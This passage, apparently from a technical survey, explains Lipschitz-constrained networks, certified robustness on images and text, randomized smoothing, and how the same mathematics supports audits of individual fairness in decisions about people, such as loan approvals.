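This reflects the part of a vector that lies in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length. Some earlier methods approximate an orthogonal matrix in a finite number of steps, and Lai and colleagues warn that the layers these methods produce can have Lipschitz constants above 1.

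*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops the formula and updates the weights directly on the set of orthogonal matrices during training. These updates are approximate, so orthogonality is restored at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). Brau and colleagues caution that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the whole computation. A careful user would therefore compute upper bounds on the norms of the trained weights before relying on a constant of 1.

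### Why ReLU units fit badly, and what GroupSort changes

ReLU units have a constant of 1, but they can lose part of a signal whenever they switch off. Splittgerber credits Huster and colleagues (2019) with proving that ReLU networks with a norm limit on each layer cannot approximate some functions that satisfy the overall limit. The absolute value is the standard example. Its slope is always 1 or $-1$, so its constant is 1. A ReLU network can write it as

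$$|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x),$$

but both weight layers then have norm $\sqrt 2$, and their product is 2. Scaling each layer down to norm 1 leaves $|x|/2$.

Adding more layers does not let the network represent the function exactly. The function has a slope of size 1 and each layer has norm at most 1, so every layer must preserve the length of a small input change. If the change reaches a unit that is off, part of it is lost. Every unit the change reaches must therefore stay on for both positive and negative $x$, which makes the network linear and unable to bend at zero.

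GroupSort units, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this loss. Sorting only rearranges the values within a group, so the Jacobian of a GroupSort layer is a permutation matrix and preserves length. Two units are enough to represent the absolute value:

1. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x, -x)/\sqrt 2$.
2. Sorting in descending order gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt 2$.
3. The second layer, with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt 2$, returns $|x|$.

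Both weight layers have norm 1, so the product is exact. Lai and colleagues use this version with groups of two, known as MaxMin. Hu and colleagues apply the absolute value directly to some of the units, which can reproduce MaxMin after an orthogonal change of coordinates. Kuang and Lin (2026) note in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* that the absolute value also keeps the Jacobian norm of its layer at 1 in every $\ell_p$ norm.

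ReLU units can work if a layer also passes its input through unchanged. The CPL layer of Meunier and colleagues (2022) computes $x - 2\theta^\top \max(0, \theta x + b)/\|\theta\|_2^2$ and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With one feature, $\theta = -1$ and $b = 0$, it computes $|x|$. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that such residual networks can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded, closed region. The objection to ReLU therefore applies to plain stacks of layers and not to the unit itself, although whether the result extends to several outputs remains open.

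### Certified accuracy on images

A Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies only a small radius if the margins are small, so these networks also need a loss function that rewards large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt 2\,cL$ to the score of every incorrect class during training, where $c$ is the radius they want. The loss is then low only if the correct class's score exceeds the others by enough to certify that radius. This method raised the median certified radius of their small image classifier from 0.012 to 1.02. If $c$ is too large, training can produce a network that returns the same answer for every input, since such a network is perfectly stable.

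Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Both are necessary because a wrong prediction can also be stable. Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and report Euclidean radii as multiples of $1/255$, which is one brightness level. At the smallest standard radius, $36/255$ or 0.14, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, or every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 levels.

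The table gives percentages. BRONet is by Lai and colleagues, and LipNeXt is by Hu and colleagues. "Extra" means that training included images from a generative model.

| Network and data | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10, extra | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
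| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, extra | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| BRONet, ImageNet, extra | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a radius of 1. It classified 41.0% of images correctly and certified 22.4%, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%. Both LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have about two billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million, so the improvement reflects size as well as design.

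Comparing networks at one radius can be misleading, because training for a larger radius lowers accuracy at smaller ones. An older CIFAR-10 network called AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius $108/255$, higher than either network in the table trained without extra images, but it classifies only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly.

Certified accuracy is also a lower limit on robust accuracy. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of $36/255$. Some of the 15.8% that it classifies correctly but does not certify may still be stable at that radius, with a Lipschitz constant too loose to prove it.

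### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies almost any classifier without bounding its weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the class that wins the most votes. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under this noise, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the vote's certified radius is

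$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16.

Brau and colleagues explain that the formula above is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over noise smooths the classifier enough that $\Phi^{-1}$ of each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, for any original network. The difference between two of them therefore has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the margin by this bound gives the formula.

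The main drawbacks of randomized smoothing are that it takes more computation and its guarantee is not certain. Certifying an input takes one pass through a Lipschitz network, while *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses 100,000 noise samples in its CIFAR-10 tests. Because the probabilities are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if the network gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Adding more noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee also covers only the vote over noisy copies, so it does not apply if a company deploys the original network.

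According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing give the best certified results for Euclidean changes. Smoothing does much better on ImageNet at larger radii. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used it to certify 71% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, by removing the noise with a generative model before classification. A Lipschitz network is the better choice when a decision must be fast or needs a guarantee without a failure probability.

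### Attacks give the opposite bound

A successful attack at distance $d$ proves that the distance to the decision boundary is at most $d$, while a certificate of radius $r$ proves that it is at least $r$. For the applicant at $(1, 1.9)$, raising $x_2$ alone changes the decision at a distance of 1.10, and the certificate is 0.95, so the true distance is between 0.95 and 1.10.

A failed attack does not prove robustness. An attack that follows the gradient from $(1, 1.9)$ moves only along $x_1$, since the gradient there is $(1, 0)$, and reaches the boundary at $(4, 1.9)$. The distance is exactly 3, the same as the false radius from the table. Both numbers are wrong because neither calculation detects the steep region above $x_2 = 2$, though an auditor might take their agreement as confirmation.

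Jacobian norms predict attacks reasonably well only when they are combined with the margin and taken as the maximum over a neighbourhood of the input. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary ResNet-56 whose margin at one CIFAR-10 image is large, at 10.2, but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24.

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between certificates and attacks into three factors, using the largest gradients they could find in place of the true Lipschitz constants.

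| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound compared with the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant compared with the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Attack distance compared with margin divided by local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The last row tests how well the Jacobian predicts the distance an attack must go. Attacks on the ordinary network had to go 1.82 times as far as predicted from the local gradient norms, and attacks on a network trained on adversarial examples had to go more than 2.4 times as far. For the margin-trained network, the prediction was within about 15%. Most of the gap for the ordinary network comes from the first row, so a better upper bound would narrow it far more than a better attack. These factors are approximate because the constants in this experiment are sampled estimates.

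In a second experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked classifiers of house numbers at distances of up to 0.5. The margin-trained network classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 21% for ordinary training and 20% for a network trained with a penalty on its weights' spectral norms. They attribute the penalty's failure to help to the network's normalization layers, which rescale signals and can undo its effect. Small weight norms are therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the calculation includes every layer. All three accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

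### Are small Euclidean changes the ones that matter?

The certified radii above exclude many changes that people would consider minor. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels out of 255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.17, about 15 times the radius of $36/255$. On ImageNet, the same change is more than 100 times that radius. Turning one black pixel white moves an image 1.73. An attacker who rotates a photograph or puts a sticker on a road sign, or an applicant who reports a different income, can also move the input more than 0.14 from the original.

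One reply is that failing at a small radius still reveals a defect, even though passing does not show that the classifier is secure. A classifier should not change its answer because each pixel changed by less than one brightness level. Hein and Andriushchenko add that the guarantee covers any change within the radius, whether it comes from an attacker, noise or a faulty sensor.

The derivation also works for distances other than the Euclidean one. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance between inputs, so one can choose a distance that counts the relevant changes as small. For brightness, let $s$ be the amount added to every pixel, and treat the margin as a function of $s$ alone. A bound on its derivative over a range of $s$ then certifies a range of brightness changes, including many far outside the Euclidean ball. The same approach works for rotation, with the angle in place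 of $s$, if the method for filling in pixels is smooth enough. However, each kind of change needs its own bound, and no list of bounds covers a new kind of change that an attacker invents.

The objection therefore rules out treating certified accuracy as a general robustness score, but it does not affect the narrower claim about robustness within a stated distance. Choosing a distance is even harder for decisions about people, because the distance determines which applicants count as similar.

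### Language models

Language models take discrete tokens as input, so researchers cannot differentiate the output with respect to the tokens themselves. The model converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, and researchers differentiate with respect to these vectors instead. They can then compute the certified radius as before, using the margin between the most likely next token and a rival. But almost all points in the resulting ball do not correspond to any text.

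A certificate covers replacing one token with another only if its radius exceeds the distance between their embeddings. If the nearest other token is at distance 1 and the certified radius is 0.1, the certificate covers no alternative text. When several tokens are replaced, the squared total distance is the sum of the squared distances for each token. Inserting one word shifts every later token to a new position, which can be a very large change in embedding space even if the meaning stays the same.

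Transformers with standard attention also lack a usable Lipschitz constant. Researchers have obtained finite constants by replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances or cosine similarities. Brau and colleagues consider these modified transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification, and know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

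The Levenshtein distance measures how far apart two texts are without using embeddings. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Any two texts are connected by a chain of single edits, so the margin's Lipschitz constant under this distance is the largest change that one edit can cause. The chain replaces the straight line in the earlier derivation, and the largest single-edit change replaces the largest Jacobian norm. If a classifier's margin is 3 and one edit can change it by at most 1.4, two edits can change it by at most 2.8, which is too little to change the predicted class.

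Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) do this with an extension of the Levenshtein distance that lets them bound each layer's Lipschitz constant. Their certificate takes a single forward pass and gives the radius as a number of edits. Like the Euclidean radius, this radius can include inputs with a different correct answer, since inserting "not" is a single edit that may reverse the correct answer.

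When a model generates text by always choosing the most likely token, its whole answer is certified to stay the same only within the smallest certified radius of any step. One close choice between two synonyms can therefore reduce the radius for the whole answer to nearly zero. For a yes-or-no question, an auditor can avoid this problem by certifying the margin between the two answers instead of the exact wording.

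## Testing whether similar people get similar outputs

An auditor can test individual fairness with the same mathematics as robustness, using a distance that measures how similar two people are for the purpose of the decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a classifier $M$ that gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes. They call it fair if every pair of people $x$ and $y$ satisfies

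$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $d$ is the fair metric and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. If the only outcomes are "approve" and "refuse", a standard choice of $D$ is the difference between the two approval probabilities. If one applicant's approval probability is 0.70, anyone at a fair distance of 0.05 from that applicant must then have an approval probability between 0.65 and 0.75.

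This is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) multiply $d$ by a general constant $L$. A certified bound of at most $L$ over all possible applicants therefore proves that a model is individually fair, and a single pair of applicants with a ratio above $L$ disproves it.

The condition applies to probabilities, and Dwork and colleagues assume that the lender draws each decision at random with the stated probability. A lender who instead approves everyone above 0.5 gives opposite decisions to applicants at 0.499 and 0.501, however small the Lipschitz constant is. But according to lecture slides from Duke University, drawing at random is fair only before the draw, and two identical applicants can still receive opposite decisions.

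### The Jacobian under a fair metric

Many fair metrics have the form

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top S\,(x-y)},$$

where $S$ is a symmetric matrix of weights with no negative eigenvalues. This is a Mahalanobis distance. If $S$ is diagonal, each entry is the weight of one feature.

A change of coordinates turns this distance into the Euclidean one. Let $u = S^{1/2}x$. The fair distance between two people is then the Euclidean distance between their values of $u$, and the network as a function of $u$ is $f(S^{-1/2}u)$. By the chain rule its Jacobian is $J S^{-1/2}$. A linear change of coordinates keeps convex regions convex, so the earlier derivation applies and the Lipschitz constant under the fair metric is

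$$L_{\text{fair}} = \max_x \big\| J(x)\, S^{-1/2} \big\|_2 .$$

For a single score with gradient $g$, the norm is $\sqrt{g^\top S^{-1} g}$. The inverse appears because a low weight on a feature makes people count as similar even when they differ a lot in it, so the output must depend only slightly on that feature.

The steepest gradient of the small network $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0, x_2-2)$ is $(1,3)$. Its constant depends heavily on the weights:

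| Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Lipschitz constant under the fair metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

If the regulator allows a constant of 5, the same network passes when the features have equal weights and fails when the second feature has weight 0.01.

In the last row, people who differ only in $x_2$ are at distance zero, so they must receive identical scores. In general, if $Sv = 0$ for some direction $v$, the derivative $J(x)v$ must be zero throughout the region. An auditor has to check this condition first. If it holds, the pseudo-inverse of $S^{1/2}$, which inverts $S^{1/2}$ only in the remaining directions, replaces $S^{-1/2}$. Without the check, using the pseudo-inverse in the last row gives a constant of 1 even though the network violates the condition.

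Jordan and Dimakis's theorem holds for any pair of norms, so it also works with other distances. For example, if $d(x,y) = \sum_j \theta_j |x_j - y_j|$ with positive weights, the constant for a single score is the largest value of $|\partial f/\partial x_j| / \theta_j$. Each weight sets a separate limit on one derivative, which is easier to explain to a regulator than a matrix.

### Where the metric comes from

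Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to refinement, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. According to Yurochkin and colleagues, others dismissed individual fairness as impractical because there was no widely accepted metric. Much of the later work therefore tries to learn the metric from data.

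One method is to train a simple model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. Its weight vector $a$ points in the direction that best reveals the attribute, and the metric ignores that direction:

$$S = I - \frac{a a^\top}{\|a\|_2^2}.$$

With several protected attributes, the metric ignores every direction in the span of their weight vectors. Suppose the model predicts sex from the two features of the small network with equal weights, so that $a = (1,1)$. The derivative of the score in that direction is $1 + 3 = 4$ where the network is steepest, so the network fails for every finite $L$. A model of these two features can pass only if it depends on $x_1 - x_2$ alone.

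This method uses regression to decide which differences between applicants to ignore. The regression finds which features predict sex, but whether those features justify different treatment is a moral question that regression cannot answer. Even if both features measure ability to repay, the metric counts two applicants as identical when one exceeds the other by the same amount in each.

A second method starts from examples that people agree are comparable. For a model that rates words as positive or negative, Yurochkin and colleagues decided that all personal names should count as equivalent. They took a list of 11,000 baby names from New York City, found the 50 main directions in which the names' 300-dimensional word vectors differ, and built a metric that ignores those directions. This method doesn't require data on anyone's race or sex.

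People can also judge directly how similar two individuals are. In 2019, Wang and colleagues studied this approach on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2020, Mukherjee and colleagues proposed two simple ways to learn fair metrics from data. Dwork and colleagues imagine an expert panel that can state the true distance $d^*$ for any pair, and ask how many questions the panel must answer to learn a metric $d$ within a factor $C$ of $d^*$. If $d \le C d^*$ for every pair, a model with constant $L$ under the learned metric has a constant of at most $CL$ under the true one, so the fairness guarantee weakens by at most a factor of $C$.

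A small absolute error in the weights, however, can change the constant greatly. If the true weight of $x_2$ is 0 and the learned weight is 0.01, the two matrices are almost equal, but the small network's constant is 30 under the learned metric and infinite under the true one. Errors matter most for features that should have little or no weight, which are often the protected attributes and their proxies.

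According to the Duke slides, a metric may be harder to learn accurately than a good classifier, and every classifier is fair under some metric. One can define $d(x,y)$ as the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $y$. A vendor who chooses the metric after training can therefore always pass the test, so an auditor should insist that the metric be chosen before training.

Disagreement about the similarity metric is a bigger obstacle to proving that a model is fair than to showing that it is unfair. A proof requires a distance for every pair of people, which depends on how much a difference in age counts relative to a difference in debt. People who disagree about that may still agree that two résumés identical except for the name deserve the same score. If a model gives two such résumés very different scores, it violates fairness under any metric those people would accept.

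### Searching for a comparable person who is treated differently

Social scientists already search for such pairs. In a correspondence study, a researcher sends employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in a well-known study of racial discrimination in 2004. Yurochkin and colleagues automate the search. For each record $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, their auditor looks for the input $x$ that maximizes

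$$\ell\big(h(x), y_i\big) - \lambda\, d(x, x_i)^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model $h$'s error. The search follows the gradient, as an adversarial attack does. The number $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the original person, and the algorithm raises it whenever the average squared distance exceeds a budget. Moving in a direction that the metric ignores is free.

The search maximizes the loss, so it finds comparable people whom the model classifies worse. It can overlook a wrongly rejected applicant whose comparable counterpart the model approves, because the counterpart has a lower loss. Maximizing the difference between the two outputs would catch this case. The budget is also an average over all records, and Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects only aggregate violations.

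They tried the method on Adult, a data set of about 45,000 people where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. To measure fairness separately from the search, they made two copies of every person, one listed as a husband and one as a wife. An ordinary network classified both copies alike for 84.8% of people. A network trained on the examples the search found did so for 93.4%, but its balanced accuracy (the mean accuracy over the two income classes) fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Removing the sensitive directions from the data before training made the classification completely insensitive to recorded sex and race, but raised agreement between the two copies only to 86.8%.

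In the word-rating task, the ordinary network's average score for names common among white Americans was 7.01 higher than for names common among Black Americans. Training with the metric built from baby names reduced this gap to 0.30. To see whether the improvement extended beyond names, Yurochkin and colleagues compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". The gap between the two sentences' scores fell from 4.10 to 0.23. When the researchers instead built the metric from the 94 names used in the evaluation, the race gap was even smaller, at 0.11. But the food gap was larger, at 1.11, so a metric can overfit the comparisons that an auditor plans to make.

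If a search finds no similar people with very different scores, that is only weak evidence that none exist, just as a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. In the small network, with weights of 1 and 0.01 for the two features, a person at $(1,3)$ is at a fair distance of only $0.1 \times 1.1 = 0.11$ from the applicant at $(1, 1.9)$. This person scores 3 points more, so the constant is at least $3/0.11 = 27$. But a search that follows the gradient from $(1,1.9)$ never changes $x_2$, so it misses this person. Starting from several random points near the applicant makes the search more likely to cross the kink.

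### Certifying every pair

To prove that no such pair exists, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, let both people vary at once. Given a distance $\varepsilon$, they bound the largest possible difference in output,

$$\delta_{\max} = \max_{d(x',x'') \le \varepsilon} |f(x') - f(x'')| ,$$

over all pairs in the input space. A robustness certificate fixes one input and varies the other, so the methods that exploit the neighbourhood of a single input do not transfer.

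*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that a Lipschitz constant of $K$ implies that $\delta_{\max}$ is at most $K\varepsilon$. The converse fails, because a limit of 0.1 on the output difference between people within distance 0.2 also allows a difference of 0.1 between two people who are almost identical. In a convex region, the limit also bounds differences over larger distances. The line between two people can be divided into steps of length $\varepsilon$, so the outputs for people $k$ steps apart differ by at most $k\,\delta_{\max}$.

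Benussi and colleagues compute their bound with a mixed-integer program:

1. Enclose each curved activation function between an upper and a lower function made of straight pieces. For ReLU units the enclosure is exact. For the sigmoid, 32 pieces bring the error down to about 0.00001.
2. Write two copies of the network into the program, one for each person.
3. Replace the condition $d(x',x'') \le \varepsilon$ with linear inequalities. For a Mahalanobis distance, rotate the features to the eigenvectors of $S$ and allow each rotated difference to be at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\Lambda_{ii}}$, where $\Lambda_{ii}$ is the eigenvalue.
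4. Maximize the difference between the two outputs. As with LipMIP, the solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound, $\delta_*$.

The third step replaces an ellipsoid with a box around it. The corners of the box can be $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the metric allows, where $n$ is the number of features, so the certificate is valid but also covers some pairs the metric does not count as similar. The full program in the paper has $\varepsilon^2$ where this derivation gives $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the printed version would make the box a fifth of the correct width and could miss violations, so anyone who reimplements the method should use $\varepsilon$.

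Benussi and colleagues tested four data sets: Adult (40 features after preprocessing), Credit (30,000 people, 144 features), German (1,000 people, 58 features) and Crime (1,993 records, 97 features). They first trained networks without the protected features and gave the solver three minutes for each. For every network, $\delta_*$ exceeded 0.5 once $\varepsilon$ reached 0.25. They conclude that similar people would receive opposite classifications. But $\delta_*$ is an upper bound, so a value above 0.5 means only that the method could not rule this out. Confirming it would require finding an actual pair of similar people whom the network classifies differently.

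They also trained networks to lower the bound. On the Adult dataset, a network with 100 hidden units reached $\delta_* = 0.0007$, compared with 0.042 for the same architecture trained with the method of Yurochkin and colleagues. Training took nine hours.

With a bound this small, two people who share all their categorical features and are a distance of 2 apart get probabilities that differ by at most 0.007, because ten steps of 0.2 connect them. Numerical features such as age therefore have almost no effect on the probabilities the network assigns. A lender who applies a threshold can still separate people whose probabilities differ by a thousandth, so the network's accuracy is not a measure of how flat its output is.

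More recent work often certifies a narrower property. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, require only that changing the protected features, with all others fixed, never changes the predicted class. They report that an earlier verification study checked 25 classifiers for this property, found violations in 19 and could not decide about the other 6. Their method starts with a network that is provably fair because its output is nearly constant, then trains it with updates that they prove preserve fairness. The updates rely on randomized response, which protects a sensitive attribute by sometimes replacing its true value with a random one.

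Their guarantee covers every input, but deleting the protected columns also immediately satisfies the definition. The networks that Benussi and colleagues could not certify had no access to those columns either. They failed because of the remaining features, some of which act as proxies for the protected attributes.

### Certifying one person at a time

In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) let a regulator define similarity with a logical rule instead of a numerical metric. Such a rule is easy to read and dispute. In their main example, two people are similar if they match on every categorical feature except race and differ by at most $\alpha$ on each numerical feature.

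The method divides the work between a data producer, who holds the personal records, and a data consumer, who builds the classifier. The producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers called a code, to place similar people close together. For each person, the producer computes a radius around their code within which the codes of all similar people must lie. The consumer then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within that radius, without needing to know the original record or the rule for which people count as similar.

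The second step requires an ordinary robustness certificate, which a Lipschitz bound can supply. The person has a fairness certificate if the classifier's certified $\ell_\infty$ radius at their code is larger than the producer's radius. Ruoss and colleagues used mixed-integer programming for both steps. On five data sets, they report certifying up to 72.6% more people than with ordinary representations, among people who were not in the encoder's training data.

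If everyone within $\alpha$ of each applicant must receive the same class, no useful classifier can be certified for every possible person. A chain of small steps links any two applicants with the same categorical features, so everyone along the chain would have to receive the same class. People near the decision boundary therefore always remain uncertified. A Lipschitz condition on probabilities avoids this problem because it lets the output change gradually along the chain.

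### Thresholds and weaker versions of the condition

A report that a model "satisfies the Lipschitz condition" is uninformative unless it gives the constant. Cole and Williamson describe any Lipschitz-continuous classifier that ignores protected attributes as individually fair. Every ReLU network with finite weights is Lipschitz-continuous, so any such classifier would qualify if it ignores protected attributes. *On the (In)Compatibility* defines the condition by requiring that for every pair of people "there exists" a constant $K$. Read literally, this allows a different $K$ for each pair, so any function satisfies the condition as long as every two people with different outputs are a nonzero distance apart.

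Finite data sets have the same problem. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, point out that any finite set of distinct people has a largest ratio of output difference to distance, so a finite constant always exists. They therefore call a model fair if the constant is at most 1. To make the measurement more stable, they use the 99th percentile of the ratios instead of the maximum.

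Neither choice is safe without further checks. A data set of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs, 1% of which is 4,995. Any five people appear in only 4,985 pairs, so the model could treat all five very differently from everyone like them without affecting the 99th percentile.

The threshold of 1 can be just as lenient. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the ratio can exceed 1 only for people less than one unit apart. With ten independent, normally distributed features, each divided by its standard deviation, fewer than one pair in 100,000 is that close, so practically every model would pass. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for simplicity and use the measure to compare models, which is easier to defend. To judge a single model against a threshold, the regulator has to derive that threshold from the decision being made. If applicants at a fair distance of 0.1 may differ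 by at most 0.05 in approval probability, then $L$ is 0.5.

Some researchers weaken the condition deliberately, because a few extreme pairs can make the exact version very restrictive. Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, compare several such definitions:

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approximate (Yona and Rothblum, 2018) | For a random pair, the output difference exceeds $d(x,y)$ by more than $\gamma$ with probability at most $\alpha$ |
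| Averaged (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) | The largest output difference within distance $\varepsilon$ of a person, averaged over people, is at most $\alpha$ |
| Uniform (Kim and colleagues) | At most a share $\alpha$ of people have anyone within distance $\varepsilon$ whose output differs by more than $\gamma$ |

The approximate version depends mostly on dissimilar pairs, since random pairs are seldom similar. The averaged version can hide a severe problem for a few people. An average difference of 0.01 may mean that everyone has a difference of 0.01, or that one person in a hundred has a difference of 1 and everyone else has none. The uniform version is the most useful for an audit because it puts an upper limit on the number of people affected, although it does not identify them, and they may all belong to one minority.

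Petersen and colleagues (2021) proposed a local relaxation, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe as requiring the function to be Lipschitz in some neighbourhood of each person. This condition also needs a stated constant. If the constant is the same everywhere and the neighbourhoods cover a convex region, the straight-line argument shows that the global condition still holds. The relaxation makes a difference only where neighbourhoods have gaps between them, because it does not limit how differently the model treats people on opposite sides of a gap.

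Consistency, another local measure, compares each person's output with the average output of their nearest neighbours. It takes little computation, but averaging can hide differences between neighbours. Someone with an output of 0.5 whose five neighbours have outputs of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 counts as perfectly consistent.

### Models that pass for the wrong reason

A model that gives everyone the same output has a Jacobian of zero and satisfies the fairness condition under every similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues point this out and treat fairness as a constraint, so the lender should choose the model with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. With finitely many people, this is a linear program. Because a constant model passes the fairness test, an audit should always report a measure of accuracy alongside the fairness constant.

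When a lender applies a threshold, dividing both the small network's score and the approval threshold by 30.1 lowers the constant for the weights 1 and 0.01 to less than 1 without changing any decision. Accuracy alone therefore cannot reveal the rescaling. Reporting the constant alongside the range of outputs that real applicants receive makes it visible.

The condition also limits the size of a difference but not its direction. Cole and Williamson point out that individual fairness would permit a college to accept mainly applicants with low test scores. In their simulation, an unconstrained classifier gave the majority group 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A penalty for unequal group outcomes reduced the ratio to 1.13, but people with scores between 0.9 and 4.0 then received lower predictions than people with a score of 0.9. Requiring that a higher score never lower the prediction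 removed this reversal and gave a ratio of 1.11. This adds the requirement that certain derivatives in the Jacobian are never negative.

### Similar treatment and unequal groups

Individual fairness allows groups to have different average outcomes, and Dwork and colleagues calculated how large the difference can be. If each member of group $A$ is paired with a member of group $B$, the approval probabilities within a pair differ by at most the fair distance between the two people, so the groups' average probabilities differ by at most the average distance over all pairs. The smallest average distance that any pairing can achieve gives the tightest limit, and is called the earthmover distance between the groups. If the groups differ in size, the pairing may split people into fractions. Dwork and colleagues prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair classifier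 reaches this limit.

In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the metric separates people with low credit scores from people with high ones. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, which are equal numbers of people. If the clusters are at distance 1 and distances within them are negligible, the earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender can offer the better loan only to the high-credit cluster, reaching 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority, and still satisfy the condition. A hostile lender could also show the low-credit cluster an advertisement designed to drive people away, losing most of the minority's business but little of the majority's.

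Requiring equal group outcomes instead would not protect individuals. A firm could interview equal shares of both groups but deliberately choose unqualified members of the minority, then cite their poor performance to justify discrimination. Making group outcomes more equal can also make the treatment of similar individuals less consistent. In Yurochkin and colleagues' experiments on the Adult dataset, a method designed to equalize group outcomes narrowed the gaps between groups but reduced agreement between predictions for the husband and wife copies from 84.8% to 80.7%.

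When the groups are far apart under the metric, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring equal group outcomes, keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. *On the (In)Compatibility* similarly allows the model to apply a different function to each group. Two people with identical qualifications may then receive different outputs because of their group, which many people would call unfair treatment. Dwork and colleagues also describe changing the metric so that a single condition can apply to everyone. If unequal schooling has depressed one group's test scores, a regulator can decide that its strongest applicants are similar to the other group's strongest applicants, even though their scores differ.

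## Measuring dependence on protected attributes with partial derivatives

Prediction sensitivity is a fairness score based on the derivatives of a model's output with respect to a protected attribute, or to features that reveal it. It doesn't require a fair metric, and computing it takes little longer than making the prediction, so a lender could check every decision in real time. But it describes the model at only one input, and it can be close to zero for a model that treats men and women very differently.

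### From one derivative to a weighted average

Maughan and Near (2020) proposed the simplest measure in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*. If the protected attribute $a$ is one of the inputs, the prediction sensitivity at $x$ is $|\partial f/\partial a|$. They suggested a monitor that raises an alarm whenever this number exceeds a threshold.

To test the idea, they trained a network on the Adult data set that predicted high incomes for women only 0.53 times as often as for men. Discarding the predictions most sensitive to sex brought the two rates closer together, and lowering the threshold for discarding brought them closer still. But discarding a prediction does not correct it, and the person still needs a decision. The feature with the highest average sensitivity was "relationship", whose values include husband and wife, and a monitor that checks only the derivative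 for sex does not measure sensitivity to that feature.

The threshold is also hard to set. Maughan and Near point out that the scale of the derivative depends on the network's weights, so 0.1 may be high for one model and low for another. They therefore advise against comparing prediction sensitivities across trained models.
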